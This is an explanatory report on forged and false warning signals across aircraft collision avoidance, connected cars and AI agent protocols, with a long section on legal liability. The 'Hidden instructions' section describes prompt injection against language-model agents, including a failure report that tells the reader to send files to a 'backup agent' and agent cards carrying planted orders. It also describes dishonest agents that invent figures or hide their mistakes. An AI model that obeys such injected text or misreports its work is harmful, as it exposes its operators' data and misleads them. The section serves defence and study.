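- **Disabled RAs: 8.1.** Airlines can remove this weakness by switching to ACAS X or upgrading the transponder.

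ACAS X avoids the second, more severe weakness by accident, because its calculations don't use the setting that the false command changes. This is therefore the only one of the two weaknesses that airlines can already repair. OPSGROUP knew of no case in which anyone had exploited it.

The manufacturers that Longo and colleagues contacted accepted the findings but saw no need to act, because the flaw lies in the standard and affects every system that follows it. Adding signatures would be slow because the standard requires TCAS to accept any correctly addressed message, so old and new equipment would have to work together for years. During that time, an attacker could pretend to be an aircraft with old equipment that can't sign messages. If new equipment ignored all unsigned messages, it would also ignore real aircraft with old equipment.

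An airline could add other checks to its own fleet without waiting for other airlines. One compares the altitude in a reply with the vertical angle from which the reply arrives. A reply that gives an altitude above the airliner is suspicious if the signal comes from the ground. Another uses the Doppler effect, the small change in frequency that movement causes, to check how fast the sender is approaching. Longo and colleagues consider these the most practical defences for now.

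### The Washington alerts of March 2025

For just over three hours on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Washington's Ronald Reagan National Airport received alerts from TCAS, their collision-avoidance system, about an aircraft that nobody could see. *Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues from a February 2026 security conference, reconstructs the events from public radio recordings and aircraft broadcasts. It identifies ten affected aircraft, eight of which received resolution advisories (RAs) telling crews to descend. Two crews reported being at around 1,200 feet. Three aircraft broke off their landings. According to OPSGROUP, the crews followed the avoidance procedures correctly and no aircraft came too close to another.

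The researchers ruled out faulty equipment because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all behaved the same way. The airport's controllers saw nothing on radar, and visibility was good enough for crews to spot another aircraft within a nautical mile. In 106 of 110 RA broadcasts, the unknown aircraft was at exactly the same altitude, which would be odd for a real aircraft flying alongside one airliner after another.

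The reported distances didn't match a single fixed position either. The best remaining explanation was a transmitter on the ground whose replies made it seem closer than it was. The researchers showed with a certified test set that this was feasible and call the events consistent with a deliberate attack.

Officials gave a different account. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been improperly testing counter-drone technology, and that the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS. FlightGlobal reports that Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), confirmed this. In April, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote to the secretaries of transportation and homeland security that the FAA had analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone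 equipment at a nearby military site. They added that the FAA had approved the equipment for a specific frequency range and with filters, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without the required notice.

Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the capital region that day. The denial doesn't necessarily contradict the letter, which left open whether the equipment was being tested or used in response to a suspected drone.

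The letter mentions an internal Department of Homeland Security investigation, but no final official finding appears to be public. In July 2026, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) still stated there had been "no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics", so the auditors evidently didn't count the Washington alerts as one.

Both accounts point to a transmitter on the ground, and Longo and colleagues themselves suggest that a counter-drone system could create false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to affect TCAS, which the aircraft's data can't settle. The FAA's analysis is the best available evidence about the source. It makes government equipment a more likely cause than a hostile attacker, but the crews would have received the same instructions in either case.

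### How the aircraft's broadcasts helped to find the source

During an RA, an aircraft broadcasts a message to the ground. If the threat seems to have an older type of transponder, the message includes the threat's direction and distance. Longo and colleagues used these messages to estimate where the false signals came from.

Their program starts with many possible positions for the transmitter. After each broadcast, it gives less weight to positions that don't fit the reported direction and distance, allowing for errors in both. As more aircraft report, the likely positions should gather in one area. In simulations of the kind of attack that best matched the events, the median error was 855 metres.

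For Washington, two encounters were enough to narrow the search to 4.3 square kilometres. The second came within 40 minutes of the first alert, so investigators could have had this estimate more than two hours before the alerts stopped. Based on all the encounters, the most likely position was about 890 metres from the centre of restricted zone P-56B.

The 4.3 square kilometres mark only a 33 per cent confidence region. By the same formula, a 95 per cent region would cover about 32 square kilometres. The method also assumes a single, stationary transmitter. A large search area can suggest that this assumption is wrong, since the median area in simulations was 155 square kilometres for moving transmitters and 5 for stationary ones. Longo and colleagues caution that "detection alone does not constitute attribution", because an attacker could choose a site that throws suspicion on someone else.

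Broadcasts can also give investigators evidence, a use that the arguments about warnings and coordinators leave out. In this case, investigators would have had much less evidence if the aircraft had avoided the false threat without announcing it. Longo and colleagues want aircraft to broadcast the threat's direction and distance even when the threat uses a newer transponder, and to do so for traffic advisories as well as RAs.

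The FAA couldn't have detected the false signals as they happened. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a second report with the same main title, found in September that the agency had no real-time monitoring for all such threats. It also found that the text messages pilots and controllers exchange were weakly protected against forgery, which could let someone send a false cancellation of a clearance. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the report's recommendations. According to GAO, FAA officials blamed tight budgets for the lack of tools, but Ryan's *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System* (2026) reports that the agency is now looking for technology to detect and locate interference. In November, five US departments agreed on a common process for testing counter-drone systems. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment* (2026)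 reports that the FAA will assess whether these systems could disrupt aircraft.

### Certificates and pseudonyms on the road

Cars have better protection than aircraft because they sign their messages. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the North American system, which gives each enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates. Each certificate works as a pseudonym, proving that the sender is an enrolled vehicle without revealing which one. The vehicle switches between pseudonyms, which makes it hard to track.

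A receiver checks each message's signature before acting on it, and rejects messages from senders who aren't enrolled. It also checks the message's timestamp and the certificate's expiry date. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine breakdown warning on Monday and resend it on Tuesday, and the receiver would accept it because the signature is still valid.

An enrolled car can still send false messages if an attacker has taken over its computer or tampered with its sensors. Engineers add misbehaviour detection, which looks for messages that are implausible or contradict other evidence. They often test it on VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated vehicle messages with the false ones labelled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of false message from VeReMi: a position that never changes, a position shifted by a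 fixed amount, random positions, random speeds, and correct data sent late.

Some false signals are much easier to detect than others. A car that sends ten random positions a second may seem to jump 200 metres between two messages, which would require a speed of 7,200 km/h. But a car that always reports its position 4 metres too far to the left appears to move normally, because its speed and heading fit its path. A receiver needs a camera or another independent measurement to notice the error. A detector's average detection rate could therefore look high even if it missed most of the shifted positions, which might make a car appear to be in the wrong lane.

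False alarms also matter because cars send so many messages. An honest car sending ten routine messages a second would trigger a false alarm about every ten seconds if a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them. A system can ignore one suspicious message with little harm, but it should exclude a car only after a pattern of suspicious messages.

Pseudonyms make such patterns harder to see. If a car sends false warnings under one pseudonym and then changes to another, receivers can't connect the two. A car with several valid pseudonyms at once might also pose as several cars to confirm its own false warning or accuse an honest car nearby.

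To exclude a car permanently, an authority must be able to link the car's pseudonyms, which means it could also reconstruct the car's journeys. One compromise splits the records between organisations, so that they can identify a car only by working together and only after enough evidence of misbehaviour. Drivers then have to trust these organisations not to cooperate for other purposes. If cars changed pseudonyms less often, misbehaviour would be easier to detect without such an authority, but the cars would also be easier for anyone to track.

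### Identity cards for software agents

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent card lists an agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements. A lead agent reads the cards of possible helpers and decides which one gets a task, usually without a person checking the choice.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) explains that A2A relies on ordinary web security to establish identity. The helper's server proves its web address with the same kind of certificate an online shop uses, and the lead agent logs in by a method named on the card, such as an access key. The certificate confirms that the lead agent has reached the right address, but anyone can register an address and publish a card there. Publishers can sign their cards but don't have to.

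Making signatures compulsory would leave many problems unsolved. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned the protocol's written rules into a map of 37 states and 76 possible steps between them. They then searched for attacks and found 11 that remain possible when every agent follows the rules and uses every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Human experts rejected about a quarter of the candidate attacks the search produced, so the method still needs human review.

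Under the A2A protocol, agents describe their own skills and nobody has to verify them. A dishonest agent can claim to be good at accounting, receive confidential accounts and return invented figures without causing a protocol error. A2A also checks identity only between agents that communicate directly. If agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, C can verify that it is dealing with B but not that the task came from A.

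The same gap would affect a failure signal on its way back. If B tells A that C has failed, A can confirm that B sent the message, but not that C reported a failure, unless C signed its own report and B passed it on unchanged. B might have misunderstood C, or might be hiding its own mistake. Lotfi and colleagues have reported the identity gap to the protocol's maintainers, along with a flaw that lets one client insert tasks into another's conversation, and are working with them on fixes.

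### Hidden instructions

Unlike TCAS units and cars' radios, language-model agents read instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a message meant only to inform an agent can also direct it. This is called prompt injection. For example, a failure report might tell the reader to send its files to a "backup agent". Failure reports suit this trick because receivers are supposed to change their plans after reading one. A signature doesn't help if the sender wrote the instruction.

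Agent cards carry the same risk before two agents start working together. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten kinds of manipulation. Some cards contain direct orders to the reader, some exaggerate the agent's abilities, and some hide suspicious text among harmless material. Another warning sign is a skill that doesn't belong, such as a weather assistant's offer to make cryptocurrency payments.

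The researchers looked for cards at 36.1 million web domains and found 310, which means that few agents were publicly available this way. They also built a filter that checks a card's format, searches for suspicious wording, and then uses a language model to judge the whole card. On 660 test cards made from real ones, the best model caught 97.0 per cent of the planted attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the harmless cards.

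If 1 per cent of 10,000 cards were malicious, a filter with those rates would catch 97 of the 100 bad cards and wrongly flag about 168 good ones. That would be acceptable if a person reviewed the flagged cards, but three malicious agents would still get through.

On a second set of 260 artificial cards, the share of attacks caught ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 per cent across nine models. One of the ten kinds of manipulation targets the checker itself, because a language model has to read hidden instructions to find them. The researchers designed the attacks in these tests, but a real attacker could keep rewriting a card until it passed.

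A fixed format protects failure signals better. Suppose an agent can send only a task number, a time and one of ten failure codes. Ordinary software can read these fields and reject anything else before the language model sees the message. The sender can still lie about having failed, but it can't add an instruction. But an agent can't use a code to explain an unusual doubt, such as one about a weight that came from an old catalogue. Agents could send the code first and put any explanation in a separate field, which the receiver treats as information and never as a request.

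### Cross-checks, limits and expiry times

A signature can't show that a warning is true, so receivers need other ways to limit the harm from false ones. The most direct is to compare the warning with what their own sensors detect. But a warning is most useful when the receiver can't see the hazard, as at the blind bend, and then the receiver can't check it either. Reports from other cars can sometimes help. If three cars report that they have just driven through the spot where a broken-down car is supposed to be, the warning is probably false or out of date. But the receiver needs to establish that the reports come from three different vehicles, which pseudonyms make harder.

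A receiver that can't check a warning can choose a response that does little harm if the warning is false. In the opening example, a car that slows from 80 to 61 km/h can stop within the 50 metres it can see. Driving the last 300 metres before the bend at 61 km/h takes about 4 seconds longer, so a forged warning would cause little delay, and slowing down could prevent a crash if the warning is genuine. In their simulations, Bosch's engineers likewise allowed only gentler braking in response to radio messages.

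Even a false warning that slows 1,000 cars by only 4 seconds each wastes more than an hour in total, and drivers who meet several false warnings may start to ignore real ones. Receivers could limit the harm by giving less weight to a sender whose earlier warnings proved false, but this works only while the sender keeps the same pseudonym.

Pilots have less time for a cautious first response, because they must act on an RA within seconds. Telling them to doubt their RAs would probably do more harm than forged signals have done so far, because the collision risk rose sharply in Chabert's simulations when one pilot didn't comply. Pilots should therefore keep following RAs, and the equipment should check signals before it issues an RA.

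Software agents usually have more time to check a warning. If a coordinator receives a message that an agent has failed, it can stop sending that agent new work and contact it directly. These steps are easy to undo. Before deleting the agent's files, moving money or giving the task to an unknown agent, the coordinator should require evidence from a second source, such as the server's own log. One forged message could then cause a short delay but not a permanent loss.

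If messages expire quickly, as emergency-brake messages do, an attacker has to keep transmitting, which gives investigators more signals to trace. A breakdown warning from a car with its ignition off stays valid for 15 minutes. Shortening that period would reduce the harm from forgery, but it would also end genuine warnings early, because a car without power can't renew them. A roadside unit or a passing car could confirm the hazard and renew the warning for it, so a warning would stay valid for long only if another vehicle or a roadside unit had detected the broken-down car.

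## Who is liable when a signal is false, missing or ignored

Suppose a forged breakdown warning makes a driverless car brake, and the car behind hits it. The forger should pay, but investigators may never find them. The injured driver then has to claim from someone else, such as the maker of the car that accepted the warning. A court can't make a program pay, so every claim is against a person, a company or a state.

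| What went wrong | Who might be liable | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm causes harm | The sender's operator or maker | Whether carelessness or a defect caused the alarm |
| An agent doesn't send a warning | The sender's operator or maker | Whether a law, a contract or reasonable expectations of safety required one |
| A receiver ignores a true warning | The receiver's operator or maker, or the sender's maker if the warning was unclear | Whether a careful receiver would have acted |
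| A receiver obeys a forged warning | The forger, or the maker of a receiver with weak security | Whether the receiver should have detected the forgery |

The body that set the protocol could contribute to any of these failures, but it is often the hardest party to hold liable.

### The Überlingen claim against the makers of TCAS

The main precedent is the litigation over the Überlingen collision, in which a Tupolev's crew followed a controller instead of their resolution advisory (RA) and TCAS never reversed the other crew's RA. The families of 30 victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the TCAS units on both aircraft. They first sued in the United States, but in 2005 a federal court in New Jersey declined the case in favour of Spain, where the Tupolev had been due to land. *Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens* (Hernández Rodríguez, 2012) explains that US courts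 often decline such cases when the claimants are foreign. The Spanish courts still applied American law, using New Jersey's rules for Honeywell and Arizona's for ACSS.

*La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015) sets out the three defects the families alleged. Three courts reached different conclusions about them.

| | Barcelona court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
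|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS failed to reverse the RAs | Not proved | Proved | Upheld |
| The software's design was defective | Not proved | Proved | Overturned |
| The pilot manual was unclear about priority | Proved | Proved | Upheld |
| Who was responsible | Air traffic control 60%, pilot 20%, makers 20% | Makers alone | Makers and air traffic control |
| Damages against the makers | $10.5 million | About $66 million | About $42 million |

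The manual didn't make clear that crews must follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. The airline had based its own manual and training on that manual, so the crew received the same unclear guidance. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) puts the first court's average award at about $349,000 per death.

The appeal court awarded at least $3 million per death. It reasoned that TCAS was the last barrier and that a reversal would have prevented the collision whatever the controller had done. The total would have been higher if Honeywell had not already settled with the families of 18 victims.

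Spain's Supreme Court rejected part of that reasoning in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015). It found that air traffic control and the TCAS makers had each failed to prevent the collision, and that their failures were about equally serious. It therefore halved ACSS's payments, as Arizona law allowed. Honeywell's stayed the same because New Jersey law divides fault only among the parties to a lawsuit, and the families had not sued air traffic control in this case. For a death valued at $3 million, Honeywell would owe $1.5 million and ACSS $750,000.

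The families could seek the missing $750,000 only from Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran air traffic control in Zurich, and they seemed unlikely to get it. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss Federal Court rejected an appeal by 51 relatives of Russian victims and found Skyguide's compensation appropriate.

The makers argued that TCAS was at worst useless, not dangerous, because it hadn't put the aircraft on a collision course. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed and compared TCAS to airbags and seat belts. If a product exists to prevent harm and a defect stops it from doing so, its maker can be liable even though someone else created the danger. This reasoning could apply to any warning system.

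The court also accepted that the Tupolev's crew was not at fault for disobeying a correct RA. The controller had told the crew to descend moments earlier and seemed to have an overview of the traffic. He also reported an aircraft where their TCAS showed none, so they could reasonably believe he had seen something TCAS had missed.

The makers won on the claim about the software's design. Engineers had proposed a better reversal rule in 2000, but the makers had to build the version approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't approve the better rule until 2009.

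This makes the finding about the missing reversal hard to reconcile with the engineering evidence. The courts treated the missing reversal as a manufacturing defect, meaning the units had not followed their own design. But Chabert's study for EUROCONTROL found that TCAS had worked as specified. If Chabert was right, the fault lay in the approved design, for which the makers were not liable, and the unclear manual would be the only remaining basis for liability. The first court thought the evidence too weak to show that the conditions for a reversal had been met. The appeal court disagreed, and the Tribunal Supremo could overturn the appeal court's finding only for an obvious error.

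### States, managers and standard-setters

The Tupolev's airline brought a separate claim against Germany, where the collision happened. RFE/RL's *Germany Ordered To Pay Russian Airline For 2002 Collision* (2006) reports that a German court ruled in the airline's favour in July 2006 but had not yet decided how much Germany must pay. Germany had argued that the Swiss controllers should be liable. According to Business Recorder, the court found that controlling airspace is a state task and that Germany had never validly transferred it to Switzerland.

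This suggests that a state can remain liable when it hands a coordinator's job to a private company. But the precedent is weak, because Germany appealed and the parties settled in 2013, before a higher court decided the question.

In 2007, a Swiss criminal court convicted four Skyguide employees, giving three managers suspended one-year sentences and the fourth employee a suspended fine. Prosecutors did not charge the head of the company, partly because they had not known about the conditions there, according to *B752/T154 Skyguide Uberlingen Germany 2002*. Excusing people for what they did not know may be fair to them, but it also gives managers a reason not to ask for bad news.

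None of these cases made the bodies behind the TCAS standard pay damages for its reversal rule. *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation*, an article in the journal Air and Space Law, identifies this as a legal gap. Standard-setters and certifiers make the design choices, but product liability doesn't cover them, and manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that they complied with the standard. The same gap could affect victims of a forged signal, because the TCAS standard requires units to accept any correctly addressed message.

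### When an admission becomes evidence

Skyguide accepted responsibility for the accident, and ACSS cited that admission in court to reduce its own share. Documents written to help fix the problem also became evidence in the lawsuit. The families' experts relied heavily on EUROCONTROL's safety studies, and the proposal to repair the reversal rule supported the claim that the makers had known about the flaw.

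An agent that broadcasts its failures creates such evidence automatically. If its operator cares only about damages, sending a warning pays only if

**A₁ × L₁ < A₀ × L₀**

- A₁ and A₀ are the chances of an accident with and without a warning.
- L₁ and L₀ are the chances that the operator has to pay if an accident happens, with and without a warning.

In an invented example, a drone's motor is failing and a crash would cause $1 million of damage. Without a warning, the chance of a crash is 4 per cent, and the victim of a crash has a 30 per cent chance of proving the operator careless, so the operator's expected payment is $12,000. A warning cuts the chance of a crash to 1 per cent but raises the victim's chance of proving carelessness to 90 per cent, because the message is evidence that the operator's system had detected the fault. The expected payment falls to $9,000, so the operator should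 want the drone to send the warning.

If the warning cuts the chance of a crash only to 2 per cent, the expected payment rises to $18,000. The operator then pays less by staying silent, even though the warning would halve the risk to everyone else.

Strict liability largely removes this conflict, because the operator pays whether or not it was careless. L₁ and L₀ are then about equal, so any warning that prevents accidents also saves the operator money. Another solution is to limit how courts and regulators can use the warning.

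### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation has long protected people who report mistakes. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA can't use a report against its sender unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty for people who reported it within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and have had no violation in the past five years.

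A 2014 European regulation similarly protects staff who report safety problems, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Both schemes mainly protect people from punishment by regulators and employers. They don't stop victims from suing an airline or a manufacturer.

The United States also restricts the use of accident reports. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use factual material its investigators gathered. The Spanish courts, by contrast, used the German investigators' report when they assessed the TCAS manual.

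The FAA already protects some automatically recorded data. Airlines can analyse recordings from routine flights under a programme it approves, and it agrees not to use the data against them or their staff except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. This could be a model for signals between machines, but flight recordings stay within the programme, while a broadcast can't be kept confidential because it immediately reaches strangers. Broadcasts could instead leave out the sender's identity, but that would make them less useful to receivers.

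A narrower protection might work better. A court could use a failure signal to establish when a motor began to fail, but not as an admission that the operator had been careless. US federal courts already follow a similar rule, under which a victim can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect.

Such a rule would need an exception for operators that ignore their own signals. If a drone reported the same fault on 20 flights and the operator kept flying it, those reports might be the victim's best evidence. This protection is only a suggestion, and operators can't rely on it today.

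### The EU's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and that AI and other software now count as products. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A carmaker that sends new warning software to older cars should therefore check whether the update is substantial.

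Several provisions matter for signals:

- **Failure to prevent harm:** If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. This resembles the Spanish ruling on TCAS.
- **Connections and security:** Courts must also consider how other products that people can be expected to use or connect with the product could foreseeably affect it, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.
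- **Shared blame:** A manufacturer can't pay a victim less because a third party also contributed. ACSS could not have halved its payments under this rule, though it could have tried to recover money from Skyguide.
- **Compliance:** A manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from following legal requirements.
- **Evidence:** Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which could include message logs. EUbusiness reports that the rules also ease the burden of proof when a case's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult.

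Suppose a new car breaks down beyond a bend and another car hits it 20 seconds later, before a 30-second timer allows the first car to send its warning. The timer comes from an industry consortium rather than a law, so the carmaker probably couldn't use the compliance defence that helped the makers of TCAS. The carmaker could argue that the wait prevents false alarms and that people can't yet expect every car to send such warnings. The victim could reply that the car had already detected a serious fault and there was no good reason to wait.

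Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, but this can extend to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

The directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A company that loses money because another company's agent falsely reported a failure can't claim under it. The directive still allows claims under national law based on contract or fault. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw them.

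### Rules and bills in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability is mainly state law, and some states have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but the early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm. In September 2025, two U.S. senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

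No US federal rule requires cars to broadcast their breakdowns, because NHTSA, the road safety regulator, withdrew its plan to make vehicle-to-vehicle radios compulsory. Some older duties to warn are harder for driverless vehicles to meet. Drivers of broken-down commercial lorries must set out triangles or similar devices within 10 minutes, but a driverless lorry has nobody to do this. In October 2025, regulators temporarily allowed Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

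NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports help regulators find dangerous patterns, but the rule doesn't require a vehicle to warn others before a crash.

### When the agents have different owners

Contract law provides the clearest answers when the dispute is between companies. Under a law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. If a carrier's agent promises to report any delay by 3 p.m. and doesn't, the buyer can claim against the carrier for breach of contract. The contract can also limit the damages.

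A company can also be liable for what its software tells people. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned a small consumer claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to deny responsibility for its agent's false failure report.

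Losses are harder to recover when the companies have no contract. Suppose a warehouse's agent wrongly broadcasts that a loading bay has failed, and an unrelated haulier cancels its deliveries. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, but the haulier loses a day's income. Many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses, partly because one mistake can affect any number of people. The haulier would probably have to show that the warehouse had accepted responsibility for the accuracy of its broadcasts.

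Scholars and international bodies have proposed ways to fill such gaps:

- **The same standard as for people:** Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a company shouldn't owe less care because it uses a program instead of a human agent. If a human dispatcher would have had to check the loading bay before announcing its failure, so should the program's owner.
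- **Traceable owners:** *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that link an agent's actions to a person or company, along with shared channels for reporting incidents. This would help when a failure report passes through several agents and the last receiver can identify only the one before it.
- **Limits on reliance:** A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, deals with surprising actions by automated systems. One party can't rely on such an action if the other could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

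Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual methods for controlling human agents will be enough for AI agents. Employers use pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but a salary doesn't motivate a program, and a program may act too fast for a person to supervise. Making the owner liable avoids the problem of motivation because owners respond to costs. But liability works only if the owner can make the agent more reliable, and agents' poor forecasts of their own failures suggest that owners can't yet do this for every kind of warning.
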